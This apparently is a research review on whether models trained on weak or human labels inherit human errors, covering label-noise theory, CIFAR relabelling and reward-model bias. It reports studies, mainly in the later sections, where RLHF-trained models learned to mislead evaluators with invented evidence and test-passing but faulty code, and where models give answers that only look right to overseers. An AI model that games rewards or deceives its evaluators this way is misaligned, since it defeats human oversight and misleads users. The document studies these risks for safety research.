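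This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 settings, each a combination of dataset, model pair and group balance. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across datasets. In all three exceptions, the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the student's data was balanced.

In that situation, the main benefit seems to come from filtering. The student tends to be less confident about the minority group, where the biased supervisor is less reliable, so the filter removes many of those examples. Removing the filter lowered average accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, while replacing the new loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point.

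The outcome for a cluster of wrong labels again depends on the student's answers after the first round of training. If the student is unsure about the cluster, the filter removes it, and the student has to rely on what it learns from the other examples. If the student is confidently right, the examples stay, but their wrong labels have little influence. If it has confidently copied the mistake, the examples stay and their wrong labels influence training at nearly full strength.

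### Choosing examples with both easy and hard features

Shin and colleagues try to find examples that contain both an easy pattern and one of the hard patterns that only the student can use. The supervisor can label these *overlap* examples correctly, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them. Their method has two steps:

1. Find the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence, and assume that they contain only the hard pattern.
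2. Among the remaining examples, select those whose representations align closely with at least one example from the first step.

They tested this with the same two models as EleutherAI, but trained only a linear classifier on the student's representation. Accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlap examples. With too few, the student could be worse than its supervisor, and with enough, it came close to a student trained on true labels. They also used the method to choose between two data sources, one with 90% overlap and the other with 10%. This did better than random sampling on some datasets, but not all.

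If the supervisor is unsure across a whole cluster, this approach could help a lot. The first step finds the cluster, and the second finds similar examples that are more likely to have correct labels. The expansion argument needs these connections between the cluster and the similar examples.

If the supervisor is confidently wrong about a cluster, the first step misses it. The method may then classify the mislabelled examples as overlap and select more of them. The keyword rule for film reviews has no measure of doubt, so it would treat "It is incredible how bad this film is" like any other positive review. Shin and colleagues' guarantee for the first step avoids this problem by assuming that the supervisor gives both answers equal probability on every example that has only the hard pattern.

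Filtering by the supervisor's confidence has also had limited success without the second step. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of labels their supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate.

### When another feature is more salient than the truth

The student's own answers are a useful guide only if the student readily distinguishes true from false on the task. EleutherAI relabelled the training data with the student's answers and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, then repeated the process. Neither round consistently improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that after many rounds, the student might settle on whatever pattern it picks out most readily, whether or not that pattern is the truth.

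In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this risk with methods that try to draw out a model's knowledge without labels for the task. One method searches the model's activations for a direction that gives opposite, confident answers to a statement and its negation. Many features besides truth can meet this requirement.

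In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the researchers added a character to the prompt who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

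Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one type of ensemble gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

These tests didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so they are only indirect evidence about students trained on weak labels. The misleading features were also unrelated to the right answer, and no weak labels favoured them. If a supervisor made mistakes based on a salient feature, its weak labels would favour that feature.

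But ignoring the weak labels isn't safe either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. The paper shows the method's limits with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than random guessing. Even inaccurate labels from someone who knew the preference would have provided some information about it.

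Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many predictors and adding true labels from a much easier task. Both helped in some cases, but neither solved the problem reliably. Their methods were often as confident about political opinions, which had no correct answer, as about mathematics. A developer without true labels could therefore see confident answers and not realise the model was following the wrong feature.

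## Are human mistakes clustered, and what follows for training on human labels?

So far the weak supervisors have mostly been small models, simple rules and researchers who corrupted labels on purpose. When people supply the labels, we can't choose which examples they get wrong, and on the hardest tasks we can't look up the right answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a capable learner will pick up human raters' mistakes because they are "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The argument is item 20 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. On this argument, the best predictor of the ratings must also predict the mistakes, so it models human psychology rather than what people want. A system that maximises the predicted ratings will then favour the cases that people rate too highly.

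The argument could fail if the learner doesn't fit the mistakes, or if a system that maximises the learner's predictions never reaches the cases where the mistakes matter.

### The reply from label noise

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI alignment, includes a reply to this kind of argument. The optimist cites the finding, described earlier, that networks tolerate many wrong labels as long as the right label is slightly more common than any wrong one. The optimist argues that if the same holds for future AI systems, biased ratings should reduce performance a little, not cause a catastrophe.

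In the comments, johnswentworth took the pessimist's side. The objection is that the optimist's claim assumes no wrong label is more common than the right one, which was always true in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments. But there are questions that most people predictably get wrong, and we should expect a network to learn the wrong answer to those.

Defenders of the reply point out that an error affecting 40% of the images of a digit is as easy to describe as one affecting 60%. Accuracy stays nearly flat as such an error becomes more common, until the wrong label is about as common as the correct one. If easily described errors were harmful in themselves, accuracy should fall steadily.

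The curve is flat partly because it counts only the network's top answer. The network's probabilities still reflect how common each wrong label is. This does little harm in a classifier, but it is more of a concern in a reward model, which learns to predict human preferences and turns the predicted probabilities into scores.

Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that the wrong labels came from a random process rather than an adversary. That is reasonable for data collected from the web, but training a model to get high ratings rewards outputs that people mistakenly rate highly.

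### A theorem about the most common label

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a result that supports both the reply and the rejoinder. They define the *relative signal strength* of the labels at each input. When there are two possible answers and no doubt about which is true, it is

signal strength = 2a − 1 if a is above one half, and 0 otherwise

where a is the probability that a label for that input is right. Labels that are right 80% of the time have a signal strength of 0.6, and labels that are right 40% of the time have none.

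Let ε be the share of inputs where the signal strength is no higher than a chosen threshold. Zhu and colleagues show that a learner that treats every label as correct has an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the number of labels grows. They also show that, with K possible answers, no method can guarantee an excess error below (1 − 1/K)ε plus a similar term.

Suppose people usually give the wrong answer to 6% of a set of yes-or-no questions and are reliable on the rest. With plenty of labels, a learner trained on all of them without correction will have an excess error of at most about 6%. No method can guarantee less than 3%, which is what a learner would get if it were told which questions people usually get wrong and guessed at random on those.

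The lower limit applies only to learners with no other information about the right answers, and a pretrained student has some. The theory also treats each input separately. The keyword rule for film reviews always gives the same review the same label, so its signal strength is zero wherever it is wrong, and all of its mistakes count towards ε in the theorem. The expansion argument can do better because it assumes that neighbouring reviews have the same true answer.

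We therefore need to know how many human labels are wrong overall, and how often most of the labels in a region are wrong.

### How people mislabel small photographs

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 50,000 small photographs each, with 10 and 100 classes. The original labels serve as the truth. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and one labelled each CIFAR-100 image.

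On CIFAR-10, about 18% of individual labels were wrong, but only 9% of majority labels were. At least one worker was wrong on 40.2% of images. We estimate from these figures that two workers were wrong about the same image 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they would be if their mistakes were independent. All three workers gave the same wrong label to only about 0.5% of images.

The researchers also checked where the mistakes fell in a model's representation. They trained a network on true labels and used its internal features to divide each class into five groups of similar images. If mistakes depended only on the class, the groups within a class would have roughly the same mix of human labels. The mixes differed much more than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). This p-value overstates the certainty because it treats ten altered versions of the same images as independent, but the differences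 are also easy to see in the published charts.

This is direct evidence that human errors are predictable from the image and more common in some parts of a representation than in others. It doesn't show that most labels in any of those parts were wrong.

In CIFAR-100, the label that workers chose most often was wrong for the pine tree, shrew and streetcar classes. Some labels counted as wrong in the dataset aren't real mistakes, though. For example, some photographs show a man holding a flatfish, and workers tended to choose "man" where the official label is "flatfish".

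Wei, Zhu and colleagues then trained networks on the human labels. For comparison, they created artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes, but with errors that did not depend on differences between images within a class.

| Human labels | Share wrong | Plain training, human labels | Plain training, artificial labels | DivideMix, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
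| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 71.1% |

The last three columns show accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, plain training was 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate with human errors than with artificial ones, so the way errors were distributed within each class mattered. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only about 1 point.

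DivideMix is a training method that keeps the labels likely to be correct and treats the remaining images as unlabelled. Trained on true labels, it reaches 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% on CIFAR-100. If we treat the labels' accuracy as the supervisor's, DivideMix has a PGR of about 0.92 with the worst CIFAR-10 labels and 0.66 with the CIFAR-100 labels. Human errors can therefore be largely correctable even when they depend on the image.

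Zhu and colleagues set a record on the same human labels with a simpler method. They took a network that had learned its features from unlabelled images and trained a linear classifier on top, treating every label as correct. This is encouraging for pretrained students, although a careful person looking at a sharper photograph would avoid most of the labelling mistakes.

### Longer, more confident and more agreeable answers

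*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators comparing chatbot answers tend to prefer longer answers and answers that agree with them. In one study it cites, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes similar biases in preference models, which also tend to favour bullet points and unnecessary jargon. These biases may come from human annotators, but a preference model can also exaggerate a weak pattern in its training data.

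Preferring a longer answer is not always a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that detailed answers are naturally longer and that users sometimes ask for detail. To identify an error, we need to know that the shorter answer was better.

Most of this evidence shows an average bias, which very different patterns of error could produce. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and raters choose it in 60% of them. They might always choose correctly when the longer answer is better, and be wrong 20% of the time, at random, when the shorter one is better. The right choice would then be the most common one for every kind of question, and a student could learn it. But the average would be the same if raters chose correctly on most subjects and always chose the longer answer on a fifth of the questions where the shorter one is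 better, which would make every label on those questions wrong.

A feature such as length is easy for a language model to detect, so a student could learn either pattern. To distinguish them, we would need to group comparisons that are similar in the student's representation and check how often raters are wrong in each group.

### Training a model to win human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns from flawed human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

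The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came either from human judgements of similar arguments or from general human preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs, and its reward was whether each program passed two very simple tests. This reward stood in for human judgement because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

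People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
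| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. After training, the models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

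The last row matters most for the label-noise debate. Before RLHF, evaluators rejected most of the model's wrong answers about the passages, but they approved most of its wrong answers afterwards. RLHF had changed the model's outputs so that mistaken verdicts on wrong answers went from the minority to the majority. These are averages, so some wrong answers may have fooled most people before training, and others may have fooled few people afterwards.

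A majority vote wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. If five evaluators judged each wrong answer independently, with the approval rates in the first column, a majority vote would lower the share of wrong answers approved from 41% to 33% before training, but raise it from 65% to 77% afterwards.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce outputs that real people predictably misjudge, even though the reward only approximates those people's judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues didn't measure whether those outputs were close together in a representation. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators were under time pressure.

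### How a good reward model can lead to bad outputs

A reward model can correct nearly all of its raters' mistakes and still give poor guidance to a model trained against it. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. Let d be how much more persuasive the correct answer is, in standard deviations of persuasiveness among ordinary answers, and suppose persuasiveness is unrelated to correctness. The log-odds that a rater chooses the correct answer are

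2 + 0.5d

On ordinary pairs, these raters choose the incorrect answer about 14% of the time. A standard reward model learns scores whose differences match the log-odds, so with enough data it learns

score = 2 × correctness + 0.5 × persuasiveness

where correctness is 1 or 0. This reward model ranks the incorrect answer higher only if it is more than 4 standard deviations more persuasive than the correct one, which happens in about 0.2% of ordinary pairs. The reward model has therefore corrected almost all of the raters' mistakes.

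Now we train a language model to get high scores. Making an answer correct adds 2 points, and so does making it 4 standard deviations more persuasive. If a question is too hard for the model to answer correctly, it can raise its score only by being more persuasive. An incorrect answer more than 4 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness scores higher than a correct answer of average persuasiveness. Most raters would also choose the incorrect answer in such a case.

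In terms of Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the share of pairs on which most raters are wrong is 0.2% in the reward model's training data, but it could be close to 100% among pairs that compare the trained model's incorrect answers with ordinary correct ones. Testing the reward model on additional ordinary pairs would not reveal this.

The example assumes that the raters' behaviour and the reward model's scores follow the same pattern far outside the range of the data. Real raters might become suspicious of an extremely persuasive answer. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues show that training can make people worse judges before they become suspicious enough to protect themselves.

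Removing one known bias may not be enough either. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. If we stop rewarding length, training can optimize more strongly for another feature, such as agreement with the user. In work the paper cites, two methods for reducing length bias also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

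### When imitating people is easy

Burns and colleagues warn that people may be easier to imitate than small models, a concern they call *imitation saliency*. Pretraining on human writing gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong, but no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes.

We can see why this matters with a linear student that has two features of equal size: the right answer, and a prediction of what the rater will say. Suppose the rater is right 80% of the time and the errors in the student's prediction are random. Let c be the correlation between the right answer and the rater's labels, and r the correlation between the student's prediction and those labels. Fitting the labels as closely as possible gives these weights:

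weight on the right answer = c(1 − r²) / (1 − c²r²)

weight on the predicted rating = r(1 − c²) / (1 − c²r²)

The second weight is larger whenever r is greater than c, so when the two features disagree, the student follows the one that matches the labels more often.

| How often the student predicts the rater's label correctly | What the student follows | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | The right answer | 100% |
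| 90% | The predicted rating | 74% |
| 100% | The predicted rating | 80% |

At 90%, the student is less accurate than the rater, because it adds its own mistakes about what the rater will say.

In this example, a perfect student starts imitating the rater once it has a better model of the rater, even though it could always represent the right answer. A small-model supervisor may leave a student in the first row of the table, while a human supervisor puts it in the second or third. In the experiment described earlier, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, which put students close to the third row, and PGR fell almost to zero.

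Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes a similar risk for reward signals. A model that understands human error well enough could learn to give answers that look right to human overseers but aren't its own best guess. To study this, the *Recommendations* propose testbeds with four steps:

1. Start with a reward that measures what we really want, and introduce systematic errors into it.
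2. Make sure the student understands those errors, for example by explaining some of them in its prompt.
3. Train the student on the flawed reward, with or without a method meant to improve oversight.
4. Test the student against the original reward.

The second step addresses imitation saliency directly, because the student doesn't have to discover the errors. But errors that can be explained briefly may be easier to copy and detect than the full range of human mistakes.

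### From human errors to a misled student

The case that a student trained on human labels will keep important human mistakes involves several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. *Some human errors are predictable from the input.* The relabelled photographs and the evaluators in the RLHF experiment both support this.
2. *On some kinds of input, most people are wrong.* This was true of three classes of photographs, and of the passage answers after RLHF. We don't know how common such inputs are in the data that developers use to train current reward models.
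3. *The student can distinguish those inputs from others.* The groups of similar photographs are some evidence for this, but they came from a network trained on true labels. For judgements of chatbot answers, the evidence discussed here is indirect.
4. *Nothing else keeps the student from learning the mistakes.* A short training run, a few true labels or knowledge from pretraining could each do so.
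5. *Further training leads to the affected inputs.* This step applies when we train a model to get high scores from a reward model. It isn't needed if the student only labels the same kinds of input as the people did.

If these steps are right, a student could plausibly correct slips of attention, mistakes peculiar to one rater, and biases that only occasionally lead to a wrong label, because most labels on similar inputs are right. The student has much less information for correcting errors when most raters share a misconception about a subject, when nobody can check the answer in the time available, or when an argument fools most of its readers.

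The same bias in human labellers can cause either scattered or clustered errors. If labellers mildly prefer confident answers, their errors are scattered when confidence varies by chance, but clustered when a model has learned to sound confident whenever it is wrong.

### Could the truth be easier to learn than human error?

The optimistic case is that a student model needs more to copy a human mistake than to learn the truth. To predict that a hurried reader will misjudge a film review, the student has to understand the review and also work out what the reader will miss, while predicting the correct label requires only understanding the review. If the student represents the truth more prominently, it will learn the truth first, and early stopping or a penalty on large weights could keep it from learning the mistakes.

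That is plausible for film reviews, where human labels are already fairly good, but the truth may be the harder concept to learn on tasks that people can't check. Deciding whether a long proof is valid, for example, can be much harder than deciding whether it looks convincing. These are also the tasks where we most need the student to do better than its labels. A sufficiently capable student might still find both concepts easy, and then the number and kind of labels would matter more.

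A related hope is that honest answers have something in common inside the model. Anthropic suggests we might use the model's own knowledge to recognise the answers it believes, without judging each answer ourselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a classifier based on a similar idea on their programming model, which was trained with ordinary RLHF. The classifier did little better than chance, although it had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The RLHF model may not have represented its faulty programs as wrong, so this result is weak evidence about more capable models.

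Differences between people are another reason for optimism. Voting among three workers halved the error rate on CIFAR-10, and people with different expertise may make different mistakes on harder tasks too. But we have to collect their judgements on the trained model's outputs. In the RLHF experiment, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward.

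More time for each judgement can also help. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the passage questions, so people could have corrected the mistakes that evaluators made in three minutes. However, the task-specific reward model was also trained on judgements made without a time limit, and training against it still made wrong answers much more convincing. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded the models for correct outputs instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often.
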